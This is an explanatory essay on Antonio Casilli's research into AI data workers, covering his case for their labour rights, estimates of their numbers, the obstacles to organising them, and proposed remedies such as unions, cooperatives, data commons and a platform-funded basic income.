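# Antonio Casilli on unions, cooperatives and collective action among AI data workers

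## Who Casilli is and why he counts clicking as work

Antonio Casilli is a professor of sociology at Télécom Paris, a school of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. He studies the people who label data, check outputs and filter content for AI companies, and he argues that they are workers and should have workers' rights, including union representation. He and his colleagues survey and interview them through a research programme called DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor). He also helps coordinate the International Network on Digital Labor (INDL), a group of scholars. His book *En attendant les robots* appeared in 2019, and a revised English edition, *Waiting for Robots*, followed in 2025. He co-wrote Henri Poulain's documentary *In the Belly of AI*, in which Kenyan data workers describe their jobs.

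Casilli was interested in work before he studied the internet. In *Digital Labor* (2015), his half of a short book with the sociologist Dominique Cardon, he recalls that he first trained as an economist at Bocconi University in Milan and then moved in circles dominated by post-operaismo, a current of Italian radical thought centered on work. He left Italy in 2001 and turned to the social study of the internet, including trolls, Wikipedia vandals and anonymous posters. Around 2012, academic bloggers began asking whether Facebook exploits its users, and the question brought him back to the subject of work.

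### Training, verifying, imitating

Data work covers the human tasks that prepare, label, check or filter the data and outputs of AI systems. For example, a self-driving car's cameras record a street, and a platform sends the images to people who may live on another continent. They mark the other cars, the traffic lights and the lanes, and label each marked area. The car's vision software needs billions of such examples to learn to recognise objects and pedestrians. Casilli (2021) describes this job in *Waiting for robots*, an article that shares its title with the book. He reports that such workers usually have no employment contract and earn a few cents per task, and that some tasks take less than a minute. He cites an estimate that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, average less than two dollars an hour. Work that a platform splits into such small tasks and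 pays for by the piece is called micro-work.

In a 2020 article, Casilli, Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville distinguished three roles for data workers: training, verification and imitation. Labelling images is training. Google's raters do verification when they mark the results of sampled searches as relevant or not. Casilli told the US news programme Democracy Now!, in *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* in August 2026, that people check ChatGPT's answers in much the same way. Sometimes data workers imitate a machine by doing by hand what the customer believes is automated.

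The book opens with a case of imitation. In *Esperando a los robots*, its Spanish edition, Casilli tells of an intern at a French start-up whose app promised to pick luxury goods for wealthy customers by machine learning. Three days in, the intern asked why the firm employed no AI engineer. One of the founders admitted that nobody had ever developed the technology. Requests from the app went to Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, where freelancers combed through each customer's social media and wrote up his or her tastes. (Casilli changed the names of both the intern and the firm, so outsiders cannot check the story.)

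Content moderators, who review posts, images or model outputs and flag what must be removed, are also data workers. Casilli calls their part in AI "machine unlearning" because they teach a model what it must not reproduce.

### From task to worker

Casilli's case for organising rests on a chain of four claims, which he has built up over a decade:

1. Companies cannot build AI systems, or keep them running, without these tasks.
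2. Platforms direct the tasks, measure how people perform them and profit from the results.
3. An activity that meets those conditions is work, whatever the platform calls it.
4. People who work under a platform's direction should have the rights of other workers, including union representation.

Casilli has had to update his claim that AI needs human workers as the technology has changed. In 2015 his examples of jobs beyond even the most advanced AI were compiling a playlist and recognising faces in photographs, and software now does both. Lamoureux (2025), in *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots*, reports that he extends the claim to generative AI in the 2025 edition, arguing that language models still need people to verify, for instance, how well they handle foreign languages and regional accents. The strongest version of his claim, in the 2021 article, is that automated systems will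 "always require some level of human intervention". His case for rights doesn't depend on this forecast, because labelling images is work now even if software later takes it over. His case for organising depends on it more, because a union bargains by threatening to withdraw work, and that threat is weak if the company will soon not need the work.

His case is stronger on direction, measurement and profit. In 2015 he set three conditions for treating an online activity as work: it produces value, some kind of contract frames it, and someone measures performance. Paid micro-work easily meets all three. Mechanical Turk workers accept Amazon's terms of service, and clients can refuse to pay for a finished task. Casilli told Democracy Now! that he and his colleagues came across a company in Madagascar that paid in rice, sugar and beans. A gauge at its entrance showed how much food each level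 of performance would earn. He describes several kinds of value in the book. Users' ratings keep a platform running, commissions and the resale of data bring in cash, and the same data are later used to build AI.

Casilli bases platform workers' claim to labor rights on their subordination, not only on the fact that they work. A self-employed plumber also works, but no employer owes her unemployment insurance, and platforms rely on this comparison when they present their workers as freelancers who like the flexibility. Casilli places digital labor in a "grey area between sub-contracting and salaried employment", as quoted in La Vie des idées's review of the 2019 book. In *Antonio Casilli*, a December 2017 interview for the Italian newspaper *il manifesto*, he told the journalist Roberto Ciccarelli that platform workers take orders as industrial employees did, but without the social protection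 and political representation those employees got in return. The rights that Lamoureux finds in the book's conclusion therefore include social protection, unemployment cover and union representation.

Casilli applies this argument very widely, but its strength depends on how much a platform tells people what to do. It is strong where a platform gives orders and weaker where it gives fewer.

### The annotator and the captcha

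Casilli uses "digital labor" to mean much more than paid data work. The term also covers the work of Uber drivers and couriers, and the unpaid activity of anyone who uses a search engine or a social network. Much of the criticism he has received is about this breadth.

A captcha is a small test that a website uses to check that a visitor is human. In the early 2010s Google's version, reCaptcha, asked visitors to type out distorted words. The words came from scanned books that software could not read, so each answer helped to digitise Google Books. A later version had visitors pick out traffic lights and vehicles, which, Casilli writes, improves the vision systems of Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. These visitors produce the same kind of data for driverless cars as annotators who are paid a few cents to tag traffic lights. Casilli wrote in 2015 that solving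 captchas is the same type of digital labor that Mechanical Turk pays for, except that it is unpaid. Crowds of micro-workers have also solved captchas for money, through a service that a Russian platform was offering by 2010.

By Casilli's own conditions, though, the annotator's task is more clearly work than the visitor's. Both people produce value, but the annotator has accepted terms that govern a job, and a client can reject the result and withhold the pay. The visitor has at most accepted a website's conditions of use, and the only measure of performance is pass or fail. An annotator also loses income by refusing the next task, whereas the visitor only loses access to a web page. Casilli partly concedes this in the 2021 article, where he grants that using a search engine hardly counts as conventional work in law or economics. In 2015 a few hundred people in Massachusetts brought a class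 action against Google over reCaptcha, which they lost. By Casilli's account, they were seeking the status of employees.

He was less guarded in 2017, when Ciccarelli asked him how platform workers could involve consumers in their claims. Casilli answered that they should start by recognising that the consumer "performs the same type of labor" as a Deliveroo courier or a Mechanical Turk worker. He added that a platform calls you a consumer when it does not want to pay you.

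Cardon had argued against Casilli in their joint book two years earlier. Lamoureux describes that exchange as a dispute over whether digital labor is coerced or disinterested. In Cardon's view, people post, rate and share because they feel like it, without orders, and calling this work makes the word too broad to be useful. Vercellone (2020), in *Les plateformes de la gratuité marchande*, quotes a passage in which Cardon credits the value to the aggregating, filtering and ranking that turn raw data into something a platform can sell, rather than to users' activity.

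Sébastien Broca, another critic whom Vercellone also discusses, objects that work is by definition conscious and voluntary, so a person who trains a vision system without knowing it cannot be working. His objection is hard to combine with Cardon's view that users are too free to be workers. The economist Jean Tirole argues that platforms already compensate users for their data with free search, messaging and video.

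Vercellone answers Broca with the example of housework, which for generations neither society nor many of the women who did it recognised as work. This is a good reply to Broca but a weaker one to Cardon, because a woman who stopped cooking faced consequences that a person who stops posting does not. To Cardon's point about value, Vercellone responds that algorithms are themselves the product of past work and could not run without a constant flow of data from users. In the book's introduction, Casilli disputes the view that "if you enjoy it, it is not work". He writes that it overlooks the tricks platforms use to make people take part, the conflict between users' economic interests and those of the platform's designers, and the badly paid moderators and click-farm workers behind the free service. The example of these workers shows that Facebook depends on paid work as well as on users' posts,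 but not that posting a holiday photo is work. Casilli has a better example against the idea of payment in kind. Facebook's translation tool asks users to correct its attempts and trains on the corrections, so the "service" they receive may be a permanent prototype.

This dispute has limited importance for unions, because paid annotators can claim a union on the narrow argument alone. If every user were a worker in the full sense, a union's potential members would include nearly everyone online, most of whom have no wage to raise and no employer to negotiate with. Casilli's own demands already treat the two groups differently. He told Ciccarelli that Mechanical Turk workers must organise for better pay and more humane conditions, and that unions have lost ground to recover there. For users, he proposed a basic income funded by a tax on platforms. The broad argument might still bring paid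 workers allies. On Facebook, an unpaid user flags an offensive post and a paid moderator decides what happens to it, and a user who sees that both are doing parts of one job may be readier to back the moderator's demands.

### How many people do it

In August 2026 Casilli said that he and his colleagues had spent six years on surveys, interviews and observation in more than 30 countries, and had interviewed more than 4,000 data workers. Fieldwork on that scale is good evidence about working conditions, but it can't establish how many data workers there are worldwide, and existing estimates of that number need to be used with care.

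In the trailer for *In the Belly of AI*, the researcher Milagros Miceli cites the World Bank for a range of roughly 150 to 430 million data workers, but the Bank's range is for people who do online gig work. Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023) estimated that there are between 154 million and 435 million of them, or 4.4 to 12.5 per cent of the global labour force, and warned that no reliable data source exists. For the lower figure, they used web scraping and traffic data to estimate unique registered workers; the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* notes that this method leaves out China. The upper figure comes from a web survey in 17 countries, and only 132.5 million of the 435 million are "main" gig workers. The rest include "marginal" ones, who do gig work for under ten hours a week and earn less than a quarter of their income from it.

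In *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, Casilli (2023) pointed out that online gig work also includes freelancing of all kinds. He was less worried about the count than about the World Bank's optimistic interpretation of it. By 2026 he was calling the Bank "very vague" about the number and saying he was "a bit suspicious" of its estimates.

Casilli's estimates of how many people do this work have varied. He told Ciccarelli in 2017 that the micro-work market had at least 100 million workers. In the book he reported estimates from 40 million to a few hundred million, and said he did not know how many hidden workers were behind AI, beyond "millions, certainly". In a November 2023 op-ed for *Libération*, he credited AI's advances to at least 150 million people. In August 2026 he put the number at "probably 160 million" for 2021, and higher since.

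That last figure comes from *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021), which Casilli cited in his 2021 article when he wrote of over 160 million online workers. The paper's total is 163 million, but it counts registered profiles, not workers. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany listed 351 online freelancing platforms, found public figures for 162 of them (about 140 million profiles), and used a machine-learning model to predict the other 23 million from each site's traffic and search popularity. Only about 19 million of the profiles had ever obtained work, and about 5 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000.

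Even the 19 million are profiles rather than people. Active freelancers in the surveys that Kässi and colleagues used worked on 1.83 platforms on average, which reduces the number to about 10 million. Several people sometimes share an account, which should raise it by about a fifth. Kässi and colleagues instead give 8.5 million, apparently because they divided by the account-sharing adjustment when they meant to multiply. The margins of error are also wide because only seven platforms disclosed how many of their members had ever worked.

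The 160 million figure therefore includes people who were not training, checking or imitating AI in 2021. Casilli worded this more carefully that year than he did later, calling micro-workers a "sizable portion" of the total. Because the figure covers only platforms, it also leaves out data workers employed by outsourcing firms such as Sama and Majorel on behalf of technology companies.

The small numbers are the useful ones for anyone trying to organise platform workers, because a person who opened an account and never got a task has no pay to bargain over. The idle profiles still weaken the bargaining position of those who do find work, since many belong to people a platform can turn to when the others hold out for more pay.

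## What keeps data workers apart, and how they find each other

A data worker who wants better pay usually has to start by finding other data workers. In interviews and in reports with his colleagues, Casilli gives four reasons why this is hard: platforms cut the work into tiny pieces, workers have no shared workplace, subcontractors stand between them and the company that needs the work, and contracts forbid them to talk. The evidence for these obstacles is good, but it is weaker for his view that companies impose silence partly to prevent solidarity.

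### Small tasks and long chains

Taskification means breaking a job into small, standard tasks that interchangeable people can do. According to *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024), a report Casilli co-wrote, this lets a client send work to an undefined crowd instead of a chosen person. A worker who turns down a badly paid task is therefore easy to replace. Workers also learn little about what they are helping to build. Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026) reports that most of the Venezuelan workers studied by the sociologist Julián Posada did not know who they were working for.

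Miceli and colleagues collected 577 questionnaires in nine European countries and held focus groups with 18 workers. Most participants had little contact with others in the same line of work and relied on internet forums. Some blamed their weak bargaining power on the lack of a shared physical space, which couriers and drivers have.

Subcontracting makes it hard to know whom to bargain with. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) describe a worker in France who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client, a US technology company, used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and had a Spanish firm recruit workers. A contractor in Italy managed the daily work. The manager in Italy may have no say over pay, and the company with the money is several contracts away. In Rest of World's *Kenya* (2025), Casilli recalls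 interviewing people at large companies who did not even know how many workers their companies had.

Unions could easily miss data workers because of how their jobs and employers are described. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) notes that outsourcing firms sometimes describe their business only as call-centre services, and that a contract may give the title "customer service representative" to someone who labels data and moderates content.

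### Agreements not to talk

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a worker promises to keep information about the job secret. Miceli and colleagues found NDAs throughout the European outsourcing firms they studied. Their evidence on platforms is mixed. Very few survey respondents mentioned an NDA, but participants in the Spanish and British focus groups said NDAs were very common. Neither result is conclusive, because the survey ran on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves academic researchers, and those focus groups had only seven members in total.

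In 2023 the outsourcing firm Telus International dismissed a worker who had spoken about his job at the Bundestag, the German parliament, saying he had broken his non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry* describes a woman who reviewed graphic content and could not tell even her psychotherapist what her job was. She said she worked for a call centre, and the counselling did not help. Faustine Makira, a former data worker in Kenya, does not name her client on camera in *In the Belly of AI*, and says she would go to jail for more than ten years if she did.

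When Democracy Now! asked Casilli in August 2026 why companies impose this silence, he gave three reasons:

- Companies do not want competitors to learn about models that are not yet on the market.
- They want to hide the workers, so that even people who are asked will deny that they help to produce AI.
- Designers fear that workers who discuss their tasks will coordinate their answers and so bias the data.

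He said the silence also serves to break solidarity. Workers who never speak to each other do not realise that they do the same work and are "one class of workers", so they do not develop class consciousness.

Casilli presents trade secrets and bias as the industry's reasons for keeping workers from discussing their work, and the worry about bias has some statistical basis. At a webinar reported in WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, he explained that companies collect many answers to a task and focus on the average. Averaging removes errors only if people make them independently, so workers who agree on their answers in advance can shift the result. That is a reason to stop workers from comparing answers, but comparing pay doesn't bias the results. Neither trade secrets nor bias explains why a moderator should hide what her job is from a therapist.

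Casilli's claim that companies want to hide and divide workers is his own interpretation, and he offered no company document in the interview to support it. Companies may instead want to avoid blame. Adio Dinika, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Rest of World that working through intermediaries limits technology companies' responsibility, because the intermediaries take the blame when bad practices come to light. A company with that aim would want its workers out of sight whether or not they were likely to organise. Under either explanation, workers lose the chance to compare conditions. A company that only wanted to protect its models could exempt pay and working conditions from the NDA.

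Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) do not always prevent organising. The moderators at the Telus site in Essen, Germany, work under NDAs, and those in the focus group said they had grown more distrustful of their colleagues. Yet the site has a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them, and it is pressing for more holiday, better pay, confidential mental health care and recognition of moderation as skilled work. Unlike platform workers, these moderators share a single employer and a building.

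### Family, neighbours and WhatsApp

DiPLab has asked workers in several countries how they keep in touch. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) compares Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at Brazil and Venezuela and adds Argentina. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) extends the research to Egypt.

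| Country | Fieldwork | How workers reach each other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 908 questionnaires; 92 interviews with workers and companies | Most work at home, often with no contact with peers | Tubaro and colleagues |
| Madagascar | 294 questionnaires; interviews with 180 workers; observation at four companies | Daily contact in small offices; some share out online tasks among relatives and friends | Tubaro and colleagues |
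| Brazil | 477 questionnaires; 15 interviews; study of online groups | 22% take part in online groups, mostly as passive readers | Tubaro and colleagues |
| Venezuela | 214 questionnaires; 22 interviews | Family, friends and neighbours; very active on Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook | Tubaro and colleagues |
| Egypt | 639 full questionnaires; ten focus groups; monitoring of online groups | Groups on Facebook, WhatsApp, Telegram and Messenger; one worker has about 20 | Raymond and colleagues |

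These samples cover users of particular platforms and firms, not whole national workforces. The Egyptian team also recruited its focus groups through social media, where people who already belong to online groups are easiest to find, so it may overstate how lively the community is.

Taskification and remote work can't fully explain isolation. Casilli and colleagues found French workers the most isolated of the four groups and the least likely to use online groups for active solidarity. Venezuelans also do small tasks from home for distant clients, yet they build communities. One man founded an online group at 18 to help newcomers to the platform Microworkers and to get help himself.

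Money probably explains part of the difference. Data work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelans surveyed, whereas over two thirds of the French did it alongside another job. Tubaro and colleagues write that low and volatile pay left most of the French workers unwilling to spend time sharing information, let alone organising. In Madagascar, workers see their colleagues every day, but the local firms that employ them are often short of money, so workers have little to win from them.

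Posada (2026) looks more closely at the Venezuelan networks in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, which draws on interviews with 38 data workers and an analysis of web traffic and annotators' instructions. He describes a couple, María and Rogelio, who heard about two platforms, Hive and Remotasks, from a friend. Their 13-year-old son tried Hive first and eventually earned 18 cents. Soon the whole family was working. They learned from YouTube and divided up the tasks, with the children annotating road images, María identifying supermarket products and Rogelio labelling warehouse items. In December 2020 they made $20 in one day. Cooperation had made them faster but gave them no influence over the rate, and pay fell sharply a few weeks later. By the summer they could not reach the $5 a week they needed to withdraw their earnings from Hive.

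Posada's findings fit DiPLab's, but the two bodies of work are not fully independent. Posada calls Casilli his mentor in Hendrix's podcast interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026).

### From sharing tips to bargaining

A group of data workers that shares tips is quite different from a union. Tips help each member earn more on the platform's terms. Groups that pool complaints or rate clients go further, because they build up evidence against whoever treats workers badly. A union negotiates pay and conditions for its members collectively, backed by the threat of a strike.

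Most of the groups in these studies share tips. Milagros Miceli and Posada, in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), report that Venezuelans use Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn each other off tasks with bugs. Smaller groups, which are hard to get into, recommend particular tasks and write guides to the instructions. These groups restrict entry for privacy and trust, but competition would also give members a reason to do so, because a good task may run out once everyone knows about it, whereas they lose nothing by posting a warning. *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Kenya, where online communities mainly help people find and keep platform work. Highly rated workers there can often get good terms on their own, which gives them less reason to act collectively. A union would be weaker without them, since clients would find them the hardest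 to replace.

Turkopticon, a group for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, now does much more than share tips. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman founded it as a website where workers could review the clients who post tasks. Workers were already recommending clients to each other on forums, but a review is a lasting record that a stranger can check before accepting a job. A review alone only helps workers avoid a bad client, who can still hire people who have not read it.

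In 2019 workers joined the founders to turn the site into a worker-led non-profit. In *Turkopticon*, Irani quotes Sherry Stanley, who did tasks from a farm in West Virginia: "Turkers know what we need from Amazon, and we’re organizing to get it." The organisers built contacts inside Amazon and began to take up the cases of people whose accounts it had suspended. They received 239 requests for help with suspensions in 2022.

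In one of these disputes, Amazon had suspended a number of US workers, most of them with long-standing accounts in excellent standing, and gave the organisers no useful answers. Turkopticon called a meeting, where the workers discovered that they had all completed the same task. An organiser who had dealt with the client for that task before got in touch, and Turkopticon counts the outcome as a win. The episode supports Casilli's point about silence, since workers whose NDA forbade them to discuss their tasks could not have made this discovery.

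But Turkopticon faces several obstacles to becoming a union. US labor law gives bargaining rights to employees, but Amazon treats Mechanical Turk workers as independent contractors, so it can listen to the organisers without having to negotiate. The organisers also can't contact every worker. After another wave of suspensions, the organiser Krista Pawloski told Computer Weekly that the group had identified hundreds of cases, but that some of those affected had never heard of Turkopticon. At the WageIndicator webinar, she said that many data workers feel lucky to get any work at all, and that this makes it hard to persuade them to fight for better treatment.

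The workers also don't all want the same thing. *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers about a proposed minimum-pay policy. Among those with an opinion, about two thirds of the Indians supported it and about two thirds of the Americans opposed it. The respondents were volunteers, and only 63 were Indian, so the exact shares are unreliable. Still, a union would have had to settle a disagreement over its most basic demand. This complicates Casilli's hope for class consciousness, because people can know that they do the same work and still see their interests differently.

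Complaining together is also risky. An Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that people who had protested as a group against a pay cut "took a ban". The researchers add that such protests occasionally succeed, but that a worker who relies on the platform to pay her bills may not want to take the risk.

Competition is the hardest of these obstacles to remove. One platform limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects. Tubaro and colleagues found that this quota pushed out slower workers, who could not submit their answers before the tasks ran out. Members of a Venezuelan group were then competing with each other for a fixed share of the work. They swapped scripts for getting around the quota, but a strike would have required each of them to give up tasks that other members, or workers in other countries, could take.

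Workers on a fixed salary do not face this problem in the same way. At Alamo, an Argentine data-work company that Miceli and Posada studied, workers organised to demand fixed pay and benefits, and the company took them on as permanent staff. An annotator there does not lose pay when a colleague labels the next image. Mechanical Turk's workers never got such an arrangement, and Amazon is now closing the platform. In *Mechanical Turk Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, published by Tech Policy Press, Turkopticon's lead organiser writes that workers had to bear the platform's risks but had little power over its rules.

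## Unions, cooperatives and shared data as remedies

Casilli wants unions to represent data workers. He has also backed worker-owned platforms, common ownership of data, and a basic income funded by a tax on platforms. What unions and cooperatives could achieve depends on their bargaining power. A union needs an employer who would lose money if its members stopped working, and a cooperative needs clients and enough capital to win them.

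### Unions for people paid by the click

Workers at Amazon's warehouse in Piacenza, in northern Italy, went on strike in November 2017. Casilli warned in the title of a blog post about the strike that industrial action that leaves out data is "doomed to be ineffective". Soon afterwards he told Ciccarelli that Piacenza was only "the visible tip of the iceberg", because the micro-workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had also been struggling for years. He said unions had to "recover lost ground" with these micro-workers, because their tasks were too small for unions to take into account.

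Casilli cited two early union initiatives. IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, had set up FairCrowdWork as a platform for data workers' claims. The CGT, a French union confederation, had created Syndicoop, which helps union officials organise employees around a campaign. Such tools can help workers find each other and make demands, but they don't oblige a platform to negotiate. Casilli noted that these initiatives were national, whereas a platform can send its tasks to another country.

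French unions have supported Casilli's research. Casilli and Tubaro (2024) report in *Temps, genre et micro-travail* that the confederation Force Ouvrière and IRES, a research institute that serves the unions, initiated the project behind DiPLab's 2019 study of micro-work in France. The two bodies helped fund that study and also funded the 2024 report. Their funding is relevant because the 2024 report makes recommendations to unions, although its survey results don't depend on those recommendations.

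The survey covered 804 micro-workers in nine European countries. Many of them logged in several times a day, yet they averaged only 45 to 48 minutes of paid work. They lost a lot of time looking for tasks, comparing platforms, maintaining their profiles and checking up on clients. Casilli and Tubaro believe that platforms fragment the work deliberately so that workers are available whenever demand peaks. They suggest that unions press platforms to count waiting as working time, guarantee a minimum payment and spread tasks more evenly.

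Suppose a worker earns €6 for 45 minutes of tasks and spends another 45 minutes finding them. She earns €4 an hour, or €8 if the search time isn't counted. If the platform had to pay for the search time too, it would have a reason to stop signing up more people than it can use. That would shrink the surplus of workers which, according to Casilli and Tubaro, drives pay down, but it would also shut some people out of the work.

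Casilli and Tubaro also want unions to help certify workers' skills. Two thirds of the people they surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree, but platforms usually don't recognize a good score earned on another platform. A certificate that other platforms accepted would make it easier for workers to leave a bad platform.

The main objection is that micro-workers have little leverage over platforms. Most of the Europeans in the survey had another main job. Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli (2019), in *How many people microwork in France?*, estimated that France had 266,126 "casual" micro-workers, who are inactive on the platforms for periods. They argue that unions should pay attention anyway, because micro-workers are at least as numerous as the country's ride-hailing and delivery workers. That is a good reason for unions to care, but an occasional worker has little reason to pay union dues, and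 her absence would hardly affect a platform.

Casilli's best answer is to change the law. In *La plateformisation comme mise au travail des usagers* (2018), he accepts that making micro-workers formal employees would be complicated, but suggests that legislators could still set a minimum hourly rate, recognise the strain of distressing tasks such as moderation, and strengthen micro-workers' right to unionise and to sue collectively. A legal minimum would protect people who can't strike effectively. But it wouldn't cover workers abroad, and Casilli and Tubaro find that European micro-workers already face growing competition from countries where labour is cheaper.

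In the interview *We need a political subject capable to think an alternative to digital*, Casilli and Marsili (2018) discuss the idea that platforms form an "oligopsony", a market in which a few buyers face many sellers. In standard economic theory, such buyers pay less than the work is worth to them, so a union could raise pay without necessarily reducing employment. But the same imbalance makes a union hard to build, because a buyer with thousands of sellers to choose from loses little when a few dozen refuse the work.

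### Cooperatives that own the platform

According to Pallez (2019) in *Le digital labor*, the 2019 book ends with two ways to resist. One is to extend the social rights that employees have won to digital labor, with unions in a central role. The other is to rebuild platforms on common ownership.

Casilli presents common ownership as a return to an old idea. In the book's introduction, he traces the concept of a platform to seventeenth-century political theology, where the word meant a programme for a church or a society. He associates that early concept with values such as holding resources in common and abolishing private property. In his view, today's companies have taken these ideals and turned them into marketing talk about "sharing".

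Lamoureux reports that the 2025 edition encourages platform cooperatives, which are online platforms that their workers or users own and govern. If a carmaker wanted labels for 100,000 street images, the owner of a commercial platform would set the commission and the rules for rejecting finished work. In a cooperative, the annotators would vote on both and could also set a minimum price per image. Any surplus would belong to them.

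But the cooperative would first have to build the software, find the carmaker and cover its costs until the carmaker paid. Outside investors usually want a say in proportion to their money, which a cooperative run on one vote per member can't offer. Owning the platform also wouldn't let the annotators control what the carmaker is willing to pay. If a few large companies buy most of the labels, they can take their orders to a cheaper rival, so voting for a minimum price may leave the members without work.

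SMart, a Belgian cooperative that Casilli mentioned to Ciccarelli, could be a more modest model. It works with freelancers and delivery riders, and Casilli said cooperatives of this kind develop mutual services for platform workers. It can be useful without taking over Deliveroo's market. A similar cooperative for data workers could pursue unpaid fees or challenge account suspensions without competing for AI companies' contracts. It would need much less capital than one that did compete, but the platforms would still set the rates.

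Casilli told Marsili that states should regulate the big platforms heavily and leave civil society free to experiment, but were doing the opposite. A cooperative would find it easier to start with that freedom, but would still need money and customers. Pallez, who admires the book, says its two routes are leads that still need developing and amount to whole political programmes.

The two routes also conflict somewhat. If a union wins better rates for image tagging, the job becomes more tolerable and its members have a reason to want it to last. Casilli told Marsili that the world did not need a new class that established digital labor "as the only way to be". He wanted a political movement that could imagine an alternative. Annotators who need money this week may still prefer the better rate.

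### Data as common property

Lamoureux links Casilli's support for cooperatives to his view of data. In the 2025 edition, Casilli treats data as a collective good that people should share fairly. A data commons would put this into practice by letting the people who produce data govern its use.

An annotator typically gets a single payment of a few cents for a label, which the client can then use to train multiple models. In a commons, the annotators would jointly decide who could use their labels and on what terms. They might charge a carmaker each time it trained a new system but let a university use the same labeled images for free. Casilli made a related demand for ordinary users in 2018, when he wrote that platforms' terms of use should specify when people own the data and content they produce.

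A data commons gives its members less leverage than it may seem to, because data are easy to copy. Annotators can withhold future work by striking, but they can't take back a file the client already has. They would have more leverage with data the client still needs, such as images of newly built roads. But they would have to act together, and the client might be able to buy similar images elsewhere.

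Governing the commons would be difficult too. If one person took a photograph, a second labelled it and a third checked the label, they would need a rule for dividing votes and money. If the commons included everyone who has ever solved a captcha, paid annotators would be a tiny minority. A commons for one group of annotators would be easier to run, and would look a lot like a cooperative that licenses its members' work.

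### A basic income from platform taxes

In his 2018 chapter, Casilli rejects the idea that platforms that profit from people's data could simply pay them for each click. He argues that each user would face a much stronger company, which could push the price down, and that people online would increasingly resemble micro-workers on piece rates. Some companies have tried versions of these payments. Microsoft offered British users vouchers for searching with Bing, and a social network called TSU gave members a commission when it made money from their profiles.

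He proposes a "digital basic income" instead, with four conditions:

- Every citizen receives it, however much or little they use the internet.
- It crosses national borders, and the amount takes account of the cost of living in each country.
- It comes on top of pensions and other benefits and does not replace them.
- A tax on platforms pays for it, with a higher effective rate for services whose revenue depends mostly on their users' work.

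As an example of the tax, he told Ciccarelli that if Google has 30 million users in Italy, then Italy should tax the profits Google makes from their activity, however few offices or data centres it has there. He credited the approach to a 2013 report for the French finance ministry and a later one for the Rockefeller Foundation.

A basic income could strengthen data workers' position even without a union. A person with another income can turn down a task that pays too little, or hold out longer in a strike. Casilli hopes it would free click workers from depending on starvation wages.

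The problem is that a tax would raise too little per person. A worldwide tax might raise $100 billion a year, about as much as Google's parent, Alphabet, made in profit in 2024. Shared among eight billion people, that would be about $12 each per year. Even an annotator in Venezuela who earns a few dollars a week could not afford to refuse work for an extra $12 a year. A rich country that kept the money for its own citizens could pay them more, but then little would reach the annotators abroad. Casilli's condition that the income should cross borders addresses this in principle, but governments would have to send tax revenue to one another's citizens.

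The proposal is more convincing as one measure among several, and Casilli places it alongside a "bundle" of labor rights that includes insurance, training, control over working hours and the right to unionize. He worries that a narrow focus on pay distracts from the rest.

### Whether AI will keep needing them

Unions, cooperatives and data commons all work better if AI companies continue to need people, and Casilli expects that they will. In *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he writes that each push to automate more human work makes AI rely more heavily on data that people produce. He argues that models learn from the past, so people have to keep updating them as social norms change. He also thinks the routine, unnoticed parts of a job are the hardest to automate because they require common sense.

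Some of Casilli's evidence is out of date. To show that machines lack common sense, he cites a 2020 article reporting that a model was better at giving the natural logarithm of π than at saying how many feet fit in a shoe. Today's models can answer both questions. In *Plateformes numériques*, Casilli (2022) argues that automation relies on a growing number of low-paid workers, and reports that the workload of workers registered with the data-work company Appen had risen by 31 per cent since March 2020. His source is an Appen blog post from April 2020, so the figure covers only a few weeks at the start of the pandemic and is little evidence of how much labour AI needs in the long run.

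Developers now have alternatives to much of the simplest data work. They use language models to label text and grade other models' answers. They also generate synthetic examples and train models on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions software can check. People still write instructions and inspect samples, but one person doing that can replace many who used to label every item. According to Lamoureux, Casilli replies that the most reliable data still come from users and annotators. This is more persuasive for judgements about language or culture than for code, which software can test.

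AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems and assess the answers. Casilli and Tubaro noticed a milder version of this change in Europe, where tasks had become longer or more complex and required a computer, not just a phone. Women made up 56 per cent of micro-workers in France in 2018 but only 42 per cent of the 2024 European sample, though the comparison is rough because the surveys cover different countries. Half of the 2024 sample was under 28. Casilli and Tubaro think the new tasks suit young people without children better than women who fit micro-work around a job and a family.

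So AI may go on needing human work while particular workers lose theirs, as Casilli's own theory allows. In the 2025 chapter, he endorses the view that automation doesn't eliminate work but "changes the persons performing it". According to Lamoureux, he applies this view to Twitter in the book. After Elon Musk bought the company, it cut its staff from 7,500 to 1,000 and left users to check facts. Casilli considers this an example of taskification, but a moderators' union would see an employer replacing its members with volunteers.

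A union's strength depends more on how hard its members are to replace than on how much human work AI requires in total. Specialist doctors who assess medical answers could bargain hard because a company would struggle to replace them. But they also have other careers, and may not see much in common with someone who tags traffic lights. People who do simple labelling need a union more, but they are losing the bargaining power that would make one effective.

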